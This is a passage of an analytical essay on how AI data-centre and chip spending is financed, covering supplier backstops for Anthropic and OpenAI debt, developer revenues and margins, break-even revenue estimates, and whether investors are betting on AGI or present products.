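6. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Should the sale raise too little, Broadcom covers what most of the lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

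The lenders hold three classes of debt, with different levels of protection.

| Class of debt | Amount, $ billion | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic stopped paying while AI XPV Platform owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $20 billion, all $20 billion would go to the A1 and A2 lenders. Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion they were owed, and the B lenders would lose all $4.5 billion of theirs. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would get back $2 billion. Broadcom's shareholders and the B lenders would therefore lose money from Anthropic's failure before anyone else in the deal.

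### What Broadcom's promise is worth

B lenders earn 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders (8.5 − 5.75). A2 lenders accept the lower rate because they have Broadcom's backstop and are first in line for Anthropic's rent and the proceeds of any sale, so the backstop accounts for only part of the gap.

The backstop is worth at most the full 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million of interest a year on $24 billion of debt. It would be worth that much if being first in line for repayment were worth nothing by itself. Being first can't be worth less than nothing, because lenders would never pay extra to be last. If being first were worth 1 point, the backstop would be worth only 1.75 points.

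This limit applies only to the interest rate on the amount that investors lent. They put $4.5 billion into the deal without Broadcom's protection, but they might not have put in $34.5 billion at 8.5%. If they would have refused, Broadcom's promise was worth more to Anthropic than the interest it saved, because Anthropic would have had fewer chips without it.

### Data-centre loans with Google's support

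Anthropic also needs buildings to house the chips. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct them. Anthropic pays Fluidstack, a cloud company that rents the buildings from the project companies, and they use that rent to repay their lenders. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

At one site, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf raised $3.2 billion for 378 megawatts of capacity. Fluidstack's first lease there lasts ten years, and Fluidstack can extend it twice, by five years each time. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in exchange for this backing.

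Lenders to Lake Mariner earn 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders earn on the chips, although both debts have large companies behind them. One likely reason is that Google's promise for each building takes effect only when the building's lease begins. Until then, lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the work. Epoch AI could not separate the value of Google's support from the other risks, because Lake Mariner has no similar debt without that support for comparison.

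If AI revenue disappointed, Google might have to pay Fluidstack's rent just as its shares in Anthropic were losing value.

### Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI

The largest proposed backstop was for OpenAI. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of financing for a data-centre campus in southern Ohio. SoftBank's SB Energy would develop the site and OpenAI would rent it. OpenAI needed the help because it had no investment-grade credit rating (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). The guarantee would cover the lease and some construction costs. Nvidia was also considering financing $350 billion of chip purchases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026).

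OpenAI and Nvidia signed a deal on August 17 that capped Nvidia's total obligation at $105 billion, well below the $250 billion reported earlier. Nvidia's shares had fallen about 4.5% during the day when the $250 billion figure came out, according to Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*. An earlier figure of $100 billion had also come out before any contract was signed. Fortune's *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal* (2025) reported in December 2025 that the agreement was still unsigned.

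The reduction is smaller than it looks, because the new guarantee covers only about half of the site. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) puts the campus's full computing capacity at 8 gigawatts. If the $250 billion was for the whole campus, Nvidia would have guaranteed about $31 billion per gigawatt. The signed deal covers 4.25 gigawatts at about $25 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia also has an option to secure the remaining 3.75 gigawatts (NVIDIA, 2026). Doing so on the same terms would raise its maximum obligation to almost $200 billion.

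The terms do protect Nvidia. It has to pay only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). Even then, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price and, if that fails, try to sell. Nvidia covers any remaining shortfall. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

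Dina describes the guarantee as covering the value of the buildings rather than OpenAI's rent. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes it more broadly, saying that the company supports "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a set value for the property. The guarantee will take effect in phases between 2028 and 2030, as the data centres open, and Nvidia's exposure will shrink as OpenAI pays rent. None of the $105 billion would pay for chips.

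Nvidia has a strong reason to take the risk. It will be the only supplier of AI chips for the part of the campus it guarantees, and it expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue each time OpenAI fills that part with a new generation of chips. The lease lasts 20 years, so OpenAI could do this several times.

### Are suppliers funding their own customers?

Michael Burry, an investor who was betting against Nvidia's shares, responded to the July report with "around and around we go". Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing. A chip maker helps a developer raise money, the developer uses it to buy or rent the chip maker's products, and the chip maker reports higher sales. Investors may then mistake those sales for evidence that AI is making money for its users.

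The description fits Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI fairly well, since OpenAI can spend that money on data centres full of Nvidia chips. It fits the guarantees less well, because no cash leaves the supplier unless the developer defaults. Nvidia says the Ohio deal isn't circular because OpenAI will pay the lease. That is true if OpenAI can pay, but the harder problem is who pays if it can't.

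Nvidia says it could find another tenant, because many kinds of company use its chips. About half of its data-centre business comes from customers other than hyperscalers (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). If OpenAI failed because its customers had moved to Anthropic or Google, another developer might well want the Ohio site.

If OpenAI failed because AI revenue was weak everywhere, other possible tenants would be cutting back too. Nvidia's chip sales would be falling just as its guarantee came due, and Broadcom would have the same problem with Anthropic's racks. FactSet found that older Nvidia chips were holding their value well in mid-2026, but attributed this partly to a shortage of compute, which a general slump would end. The resale market for TPUs is also young, since Google found its first large outside customer for them less than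 a year before FactSet wrote. The backstops therefore protect lenders well against the failure of one developer, but less well against the industry-wide disappointment at issue in the argument about commercial returns.

Epoch AI nevertheless concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its main evidence was that investors had committed nearly $50 billion of debt to Anthropic's plans, much of it before the company's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Anthropic didn't need to have the money itself, and Epoch AI thought other developers wouldn't either. The $4.5 billion of B debt also shows that some investors would lend against Anthropic's rent and its chips without a supplier's promise.

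But that was a small part of the total, because Broadcom or Google stood behind about $45 billion of the nearly $50 billion, or 91%. This shows that outside investors will lend a great deal when a large supplier shares the risk, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would lend to a developer alone. Anthropic is also a favourable case, because its revenue then grew about fivefold in five months.

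I think Epoch AI is right about the near term, and the critics are right about where the risk has gone.

 Suppliers' promises are keeping credit available, and in exchange the suppliers will share the losses if developers can't pay.

How long this can last depends on whether lenders come to trust the developers themselves. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the $34.5 billion deal as the first in a programme for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028. If every gigawatt needed a backstop of up to $29 billion, Broadcom's guarantees could total about $580 billion, minus whatever the developers had already repaid. Epoch AI expects later deals to be cheaper and easier to finance if developers pay their rent on time, which might let Broadcom guarantee a smaller share.

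Nvidia is also trying to bring in more outside money. In August, it and six financial institutions launched platforms to raise more than $500 billion from other investors for AI infrastructure. A month earlier, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission had concluded that certain data-centre debt falls outside a rule that makes the sponsors of some debt deals keep part of the risk. Hong points out that this makes it easier for Nvidia to use other people's money instead of carrying the risk itself. If those deals went bad, outside investors would bear more of the loss.

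## How much revenue the spending requires

How much a data centre must earn depends mainly on what it cost, how long its equipment lasts and what return investors expect. Guarantees and loans have less effect on that amount, but they determine who loses money if the data centre earns too little.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a company spends K on equipment that lasts L years, and its investors expect a return of r a year. If the equipment brings in the same amount every year, that amount must cover the running costs plus a yearly charge of

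K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

Banks calculate fixed-rate mortgage payments the same way. Each payment covers the interest on the remaining balance and repays part of the loan, and the last payment pays off the rest.

The world was on course to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI data centres in 2026. If $1 trillion of data centres lasts five years and the owners require a 10% annual return, the annual charge is $100 billion divided by 0.379 (1 − 1.1^−5), or about $264 billion. Over five years the owners would collect $1.32 trillion, enough to recover the original $1 trillion and earn a $320 billion return.

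If companies spent $1 trillion every year, the charge would rise by $264 billion a year until five years' purchases were in use. It would then level off at about $1.3 trillion a year, because each new batch of equipment would replace one that had reached the end of its life.

| Yearly charge on one $1 trillion purchase, $ billion | 5% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year life | 367 | 402 | 438 |
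| Five-year life | 231 | 264 | 298 |
| Seven-year life | 173 | 205 | 240 |

For a single purchase, the annual charge depends most on how long the equipment lasts. At a 10% return, the charge halves if the equipment lasts seven years instead of three. Tripling the return from 5% to 15% raises the annual charge on equipment that lasts five years by only 29%.

If companies keep spending $1 trillion every year, however, longer-lasting equipment raises the revenue they need. At a 10% return, they eventually need $1.21 trillion a year if equipment lasts three years and $1.44 trillion if it lasts seven. With the longer life, each dollar's worth of equipment has to earn only about half as much per year, but the companies have $7 trillion of equipment in use instead of $3 trillion.

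Running costs add little to the total. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 trillion buys about 26 gigawatts of capacity, which costs $24 billion a year to run and brings the yearly total to $288 billion. Epoch AI's cost model gives $224 billion for the same sites, partly because it accounts for buildings lasting longer than servers.

The owner of the equipment must receive these sums. A developer that rents the equipment has other expenses too, so its customers must pay more than the rent. Excluding $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026 were about 1.6 times its compute bill. At that ratio, developers with $288 billion a year in compute costs would need about $460 billion a year from customers to cover their operating expenses.

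### How long AI chips stay useful

A chip's useful life ends when it no longer earns more than it costs to run. This can happen well before it breaks, mainly because better chips come out. If new chips become 30% more cost-effective each year and rental prices fall to match, a chip will earn 77% as much in its second year as in its first, and 35% as much in its fifth.

Owners would then need most of their money early. To earn 10% on $1 trillion over five years, they would have to collect $397 billion in the first year, falling to $139 billion in the fifth. A level charge of $264 billion a year doesn't show how much depends on the first two or three years.

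In 2026 rental prices rose instead, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2, although Epoch AI thought the price might include a large premium. Anthropic has also leased Google's chips for five years.

Old chips still find users largely because customers want more tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, than all the world's chips can produce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a model of token supply. Supply was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand appeared to be growing about tenfold.

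Five years is therefore a reasonable assumption while demand is strong, but a risky one for testing the effects of weak demand. In a slump, revenue would fall and older chips would lose their users sooner, leaving owners less time to recover what they paid.

Researchers could keep using the chips even if investors lost most of their money. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, but only $0.9 billion of that is for running it. Once the site is built, its owner loses less by renting it out for $2 billion a year than by closing it.

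### What AI companies earn

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion in November, and Sacra, a company that researches private businesses, estimates in its profile *Anthropic* that Anthropic's reached $80 billion at the end of October. Together, these later figures total about $130 billion.

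| Annualized revenue, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| End of March | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| July to August | 40 | 65 | 105 |
| October to November | 50 | 80 | 130 |

Growth in the two developers' combined revenue has slowed sharply. Revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again. Between January and August it was growing at a rate of 7.5-fold a year. In roughly the next three months it rose by 24%, a pace that would multiply revenue by about 2.3 in a year, which very few companies of this size have ever matched.

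You and Bye offer a possible explanation for the slowdown. Coding agents (AI systems that write and test software with little help) became widely useful around the end of 2025, and customers rushed to adopt them. Growth from such a rush fades once most of the likely customers have signed up. It could return if models gain another major ability, such as handling large projects alone or automating office work outside programming.

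They also argue that revenue would keep growing for a while if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have yet to adopt existing ones. They would expect AI to eventually become a trillion-dollar industry if the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion by August 2027, even if progress stopped then. At the recent pace, that revenue would be close to $300 billion by late 2027.

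Anthropic's growth has come largely from existing customers using its models more. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September, Rijo reported, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges, according to Sacra, and customers can cut that spending quickly.

Estimates for the whole industry are less certain. You and Bye cite the research firm Exponential View, which put generative AI revenue at about $175 billion in June and close to $200 billion by August. If revenue at every company other than OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed flat since then, the total would now be about $225 billion, so the true figure is probably higher. MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue* gives a narrower count of nearly $80 billion at 34 AI start-ups in mid-2026.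 Established companies would have to account for most of the difference, and their AI sales are hard to separate from their other sales.

### Why the revenue figures are hard to compare

Annualized and booked revenue can differ widely. Anthropic ended March 2026 with $30 billion in annualized revenue, but it booked only $4.7 billion that quarter, which would make $19 billion over a year. OpenAI booked more that quarter, $5.7 billion according to A Letter a Day (2026), an investing newsletter, even though its annualized revenue at the end of March was lower.

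Anthropic and OpenAI also account differently for sales through cloud partners. When a customer pays $100 for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) quotes accounting professor Francine McKenna, who says the choice depends on which company controls the sale and is responsible for delivering the product.

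Axios reported that Anthropic's revenue would be 6–10% lower under the other method, so $80 billion would become $72–75 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. The providers therefore probably keep about 12–20% of those sales. The choice of method doesn't affect Anthropic's profit, because its revenue and expenses would fall by the same amount.

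### Revenue against requirement

Comparing the industry's AI revenue with its spending on data centres overstates the shortfall, because many of the chips are used for other work. Google and Meta probably use only about half of theirs for frontier AI. Chips that run the systems for choosing posts and advertisements can earn back their cost through higher advertising revenue, which isn't counted as generative AI revenue.

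The following estimate uses TrendForce's capex figures, which imply that the nine large cloud companies spent about $465 billion in 2025. It assumes that half of their data-centre capacity serves generative AI, that developers' total costs are 1.6 times their compute costs, and that all the equipment is running. The lower figure in each range comes from Epoch AI's cost model, and the higher one from the formula with a five-year life and a 10% return.

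| $ billion | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex since the start of 2025 | 1,420 | 2,920 |
| Yearly cost of owning and running it | 320–410 | 650–840 |
| Half of that cost, for generative AI | 160–200 | 330–420 |
| Revenue needed from generative AI customers | 250–330 | 520–670 |

Revenue of about $225 billion is somewhat below the 2026 range. If it kept growing 2.3-fold a year, it would be about $520 billion in late 2027, just reaching the bottom of that year's range. If it grew by 50%, to about $340 billion, it would fall well short.

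The result depends heavily on how much of the equipment serves generative AI, which nobody outside the companies knows well. A share of two-thirds instead of half would raise every revenue requirement by a third. The estimate also leaves out equipment bought before 2025, and the nine companies' capex is an imperfect measure of AI spending. The investments could still succeed after a revenue shortfall in one year, since equipment can earn more later, but falling rental prices would make the lost revenue hard to recover.

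Anthropic's contracts require it to pay about $70 billion in the 12 months from the end of September, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If that is roughly its compute bill for the year, it needs about $110 billion of revenue to break even. Its annualized revenue in October was $80 billion, so it would have to grow by about 40%, which is far slower than its growth so far.

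Later payments are larger. Sacra reports that Anthropic expects to incur $447.5 billion of its commitments before 2031, or about $105 billion a year, which at the same ratio would require average revenue of about $170 billion. At the end of September, Anthropic had contracts for only $13.8 billion of future sales, enough to cover about a fifth of the next year's payments. The rest would have to come from new sales or from its $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit.

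Paying for compute is also easier than justifying a share price. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030. Reaching that range from $80 billion would take growth of roughly 44–54% a year for four years.

### Profitable sales, unprofitable companies

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of serving customers. A developer can have a high gross margin and still lose money because research on its next model costs more than its current model earns.

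Lantern, the invented developer with $100 million of revenue, shows how this happens. In its first year it spent $25 million on inference, $35 million on R&D compute and $20 million on everything else, leaving a $20 million surplus. Suppose that in the second year its revenue, inference costs and other costs all double, but its spending on R&D compute quadruples to $140 million. It loses $30 million, though its gross margin is still 75%. The model it developed in the first year for $35 million has brought in $110 million after inference and other costs. Each model can therefore pay for itself while the company loses money every year.

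Anthropic expected $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025, with $1.8 billion left after paying for inference, a gross margin of 40%. In Epoch AI's breakdown, R&D compute and about $2.9 billion of other costs resulted in a loss of $5.2 billion. Without the R&D compute, Anthropic would still have lost $1.1 billion, though that figure includes some research spending because researchers' pay is among the other costs.

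Serving customers has since become much more profitable. Kahn reported that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on it in the first half of 2026, which was only 15% of the company's revenue. If cloud providers took another 6–10%, the gross margin would be roughly 75–79%, before smaller direct costs such as customer support. Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook had estimated a margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That is probably far too low for serving customers, because subtracting the cloud providers' cut and all of that quarter's compute costs, including research, gives about the same figure.

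| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure, $ billion | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating profit or loss, $ billion | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

Tully reported that in the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned more than two dollars. Costly short-term compute reversed part of that gain in the third quarter, but the adjusted margin, which excludes stock-based pay and donation charges, stayed positive. Nolan noted that adjusted profit rose slightly in dollars.

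Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge related to its financing agreements. Much of this charge arose because Anthropic had become more valuable, which raised the value of notes that investors could convert into its shares. The charge used no cash and was unrelated to whether customers were paying enough to cover the cost of compute.

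OpenAI is further from breaking even than Anthropic. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. If it still divides its compute evenly between research and inference, it could cut all its R&D compute and still lose about $7 billion a quarter. Research alone would then not explain OpenAI's losses, though it largely explains Anthropic's.

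### The $600 billion question

The best-known estimate of how much revenue the industry needs is $600 billion, from Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* (June 2024). The investor David Cahn started with a forecast of Nvidia's yearly sales rate, about $150 billion. He doubled it to $300 billion because chips made up about half the cost of running a data centre, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% gross margin.

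The $600 billion was the revenue needed over the whole life of one year's purchases, though people often quote it as an annual figure. Annual revenue would also need to reach $600 billion if companies bought the same amount of equipment every year for long enough. If equipment lasts five years, for example, then once five yearly batches are in use, a fifth of the lifetime revenue from each adds up to $600 billion a year.

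Cahn compared this requirement with OpenAI's revenue of $3.4 billion and generous guesses for other companies. He assumed that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each earn $10 billion a year from AI, and that six others would each earn $5 billion. That still left a gap of about $500 billion.

More than two years later, the industry's annualized revenue is still well below $600 billion. Cahn has since raised the requirement to $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026 (dcahn, 2026, *AI's $1.5T Question*). The gap between required and actual revenue has grown to about $1.3 trillion, but it has shrunk a great deal relative to revenue. The requirement was 176 times OpenAI's revenue in 2024, when OpenAI had most of the market. In mid-2026 it was about 14 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and 7.5 times Exponential View's figure for the whole industry.

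His forecasts about chips have had mixed results. He expected a new shortage when Nvidia's next chips arrived, but he thought renting out chips was becoming a commodity business with little power to raise prices. He warned that investors overestimated how much the H100s they were buying would be worth in three or four years. The price rises of 2026 count against him so far, though his forecast was for mid-2027 to mid-2028.

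Cahn expected overbuilding to hurt investors and help new companies, which would get cheaper compute. He never argued that a shortfall would stop AI development. If he was right about compute prices, poor returns on one generation of data centres could make research cheaper for a time, even as they discouraged investors from paying for the next.

### When a more expensive model pays for itself

Break-even revenue shows whether spending can recover its cost, but a company that wants the most profit must also decide when to stop spending more. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model that decision for a company that trains a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, and sells its output by the token. The company has no competitors and makes three choices:

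- n, the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model
- d, the number of tokens it trains on
- t, the number of tokens it sells

The model's quality, q, is the smaller of a·n^α and b·d^β, where n is the model's size and d is the amount of training data. The company must therefore increase both to improve quality. Better training methods raise a and b. The exponents are about 0.3, so a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much data, is only about twice as good (10^0.3 ≈ 2).

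Customers pay more per token for a better model and less if the company sells more tokens. The price is ω·f(q) − δ·t, where f describes how demand responds to quality, and ω and δ are constants. Training takes about 6nd calculations and serving customers takes 2nt, so if one dollar buys E calculations, profit is

t × (ω·f(q) − δ·t) − (6nd + 2nt) / E

A better model lets an AI company charge more for every token it sells, so the company should keep spending on training until another dollar adds only a dollar of profit from sales. Cheaper hardware and better methods change how much it should spend. They justify spending more if they make quality cheaper and customers value that quality enough.

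How much they value it depends on f. In the model, each customer starts paying once quality passes a personal threshold, and γ describes how those thresholds are spread. At γ = 0, each doubling of quality adds the same number of customers. At γ = −1, each equal increase in quality adds the same number, so demand never tapers off.

Hao and Merrill calculated the fastest that training spending could grow while still maximizing profit. They used Epoch AI's estimates that hardware gives 1.37 times as much compute per dollar each year and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three.

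| Fastest profitable growth in training spending | Hardware keeps improving | Hardware stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 4.11× a year | 3× a year |
| γ = −1 | 7.59× a year | 4.66× a year |

They compared these limits with actual growth of fivefold a year. If hardware keeps improving, that growth is too fast at γ = 0, acceptable at γ = −1, and equal to the limit at about γ = −0.77. If hardware stopped improving, it would be too fast at both γ = 0 and γ = −1. Better methods would still justify some growth in spending, but falling chip prices would no longer help pay for it.

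This comparison is flawed because the limits apply to dollars, while the fivefold figure is growth in compute. If each dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute every year, spending needs to grow only about 3.65-fold (5 / 1.37) for compute to grow fivefold, which is within the limit even at γ = 0. Current growth therefore looks less excessive than Hao and Merrill concluded. Their result for stalled hardware still holds if developers insist on fivefold growth in compute, because without hardware gains spending would have to grow fivefold too.

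The 7.59 and 4.66 also seem to contain small errors. With α = 0.3, the paper's formula gives about 8.6 and 4.8, so the first limit is still above five and the second is still below it. All four numbers are upper limits, so growth below them isn't necessarily the most profitable choice, and Hao and Merrill think tighter limits are possible.

The advice changes completely if the company has already used all the useful training data it can get. A larger model then adds no quality. Cheaper chips let the company train the same model for less, so the most profitable level of spending falls as hardware improves.

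The theory leaves out several reasons why developers might spend more. A rival's better model can take away customers, so a developer may have to improve its own just to keep its sales. The theory also assumes a fixed number of potential buyers, although much of AI's recent revenue growth came from people adopting existing models. Hao and Merrill acknowledge that demand could rise faster than quality if AI proves exceptionally transformative, and that better models might speed up improvements in hardware and training methods. Either would raise the limits. However, the theory counts only the final training run, not the experiments that lead up to it.

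## Whether investors are betting on AGI or on present products

A developer that loses money every year can still raise capital if investors expect its later models to earn far more. The statement that AI development depends on commercial returns can therefore mean three different things:

- The products claim: investment will continue only if today's products earn enough revenue.
- The expectations claim: investment will continue only if investors expect AGI-scale profits later.
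- The arrival claim: investment will continue only if AGI arrives and pays.

The claim that investors are betting on present products fails for a company with another source of money. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, a frontier model, and three days later it made another model free to download. Meta funds both with advertising revenue and, as Patience (2026) pointed out in *Patience on AI*, "makes no money directly from either".

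The claim that investors are betting on AGI fails if a very successful software business would satisfy them. By PitchBook's estimate, Anthropic needs at most $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its earlier valuation. AGI-scale revenue would be far larger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) treats this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. Anthropic would need less than 1% of that to reach $450 billion.

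The arrival claim fails because investors pay before they know the outcome. OpenAI capped its first backers' returns at 100 times their investment, according to Fortune. An investor who wants 10% a year for ten years needs 2.6 times the original sum back. A 2.6% chance of reaching the cap would be enough, even if the investor lost everything otherwise, and researchers would spend the money whether or not the investment paid off. Repeated delays would eventually matter, though, because investors who require 15% a year value a payoff half as much if it moves five years further away.

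### What the spending implies

A working paper by Wachter and Wachter from the US National Bureau of Economic Research tries to infer companies' expectations from their capital spending. It assumes that companies invest until the last dollar is expected to earn just enough to cover its cost and the return investors require. Under that assumption, the amount they spend shows how productive they think their equipment will be.

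In the model, the AI sector's output is z^(1−α) × K^α, where K is its capital, z is its productivity and α is one third. Each extra dollar of capital adds less output than the one before, so companies invest until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. If z triples, the most profitable amount of capital also triples. Growth in capital therefore shows how much productivity has grown.

The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion on capex in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced worn-out equipment, and that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so the companies owned $620 billion of it. They expect capex to total $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. If productivity rises by a factor of g, that sum has to cover three things:

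- replacing worn-out equipment in the first year: 155
- expanding the stock of equipment: 620 × (g − 1)
- replacing worn-out equipment in the next three years: 3 × 0.25 × 620 × g

Setting the total equal to 2,452 gives g ≈ 2.7. The result is fairly robust. It would be about 2.5 if equipment lasted five years rather than four, and 3.0 if it lasted three.

A 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity would add about 5 percentage points to US economic growth by 2030. This is far more than the 0.7-point gain in productivity over ten years that the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated, but far less than most people expect from AGI. Wachter and Wachter also describe scenarios with one or two more jumps of the same size, and two more would add 58 points. They set the chance of those jumps at 50% a year for two years because that expresses the greatest uncertainty, rather than inferring it from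 capex. Amodei's prediction would take about three more jumps.

The hyperscalers' spending therefore makes sense whether or not they are partly betting on AGI. In the model, a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in productivity the following year raises the most profitable amount of capital by 78%. Companies would want about as much equipment after a 1.5-fold rise with a 50% chance of that jump as they would after a 2.7-fold rise with no further jump expected (1.5 × 1.78 ≈ 2.7). An outsider couldn't tell from capex alone which situation they thought they were in.

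The companies could also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare a possible bubble to the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. A race for market share could also lead to overinvestment, so Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise still ranged from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle, so the race alone doesn't explain the result. Cautious managers or companies protecting a monopoly would instead invest too little, and the true rise would then be larger than 2.7-fold.

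### What developers tell investors

In 2019 OpenAI had nothing to sell, so its investors had to rely on expectations. When an interviewer asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, how it would make money, he said he had "no idea". *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) reports that he also described a "soft promise" to investors that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return for you". The audience laughed, but Altman said he really believed it.

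Merchant argues that the idea of AGI took the place of a business model. Investors had grown used to backing grand plans while interest rates were very low, but when rates rose and computing costs grew, OpenAI came under pressure to sell something. OpenAI funded its early research on expectations alone, but it has never had to fund development on today's scale that way.

In 2024, Altman told Stanford students that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, provided it could pay its bills while making AGI (Fortune, 2024). Two years later, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute alone, although sales would cover part of that.

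Current offering documents give investors more ordinary reasons to buy, along with some extraordinary ones. Anthropic's IPO filing described risks to a business that sells present products. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the company told investors that its success depended largely on having the best frontier models. It also warned that customers could cut their usage quickly, while some of its computing contracts required minimum payments regardless of demand.

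Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as a bet on "closing the loop", meaning AI systems that develop better AI systems. In his view, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its models "increasingly perform our research". The company also warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so even a shareholder who was right about AGI might never profit from it.

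SpaceX asks investors to bet on even faster growth. Wachter and Wachter report that its May 2026 filing set a goal of launching 100 gigawatts of AI computing into orbit each year. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt for sites on the ground, that much capacity would cost $3.8 trillion a year, about four times what the world was spending on AI data centres in 2026.

### Reasons to spend without a profit

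Leaving aside governments, which may want AGI for security, four motives could keep money flowing after an ordinary investor would have stopped.

The first is defending an existing business. Meta's advertising revenue was running at about $252 billion a year in the third quarter, and Wachter and Wachter give a forecast of $135 billion for its 2026 capex. With a five-year life and a 10% return, equipment at that price has to be worth about $36 billion a year. If Meta bought it only to protect its advertising, AI would have to threaten at least 14% of that revenue. After five years of spending at the same rate, the figure would be about 70%. Defence could therefore justify a year or two of such spending, but becomes less convincing as the equipment accumulates. Some of Meta's chips also improve its advertising directly, which lowers the threshold. Meta's free cash flow is only slightly negative,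 so the company could probably sustain its present spending for years if advertising stayed strong, but it could not keep increasing that spending without outside money.

Fear of falling behind can make a whole industry spend more than it can earn. Suppose five companies compete for a $100 billion prize and each thinks it has a 30% chance of winning. Each might spend up to $30 billion in pursuit of a profit, so together they could spend $150 billion. Their estimates can't all be right, because the chances add up to 150%. The spending can last until the companies that are behind run out of money or lower their estimates.

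Founders' voting control protects a company from impatient shareholders. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders receive a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters and no claim on profits. A separate trust can appoint most of the board. Kedrosky (2026) summarizes the arrangement in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* as "Shareholders Supply Capital, Not Control". New shareholders therefore couldn't force the company to cut its research.

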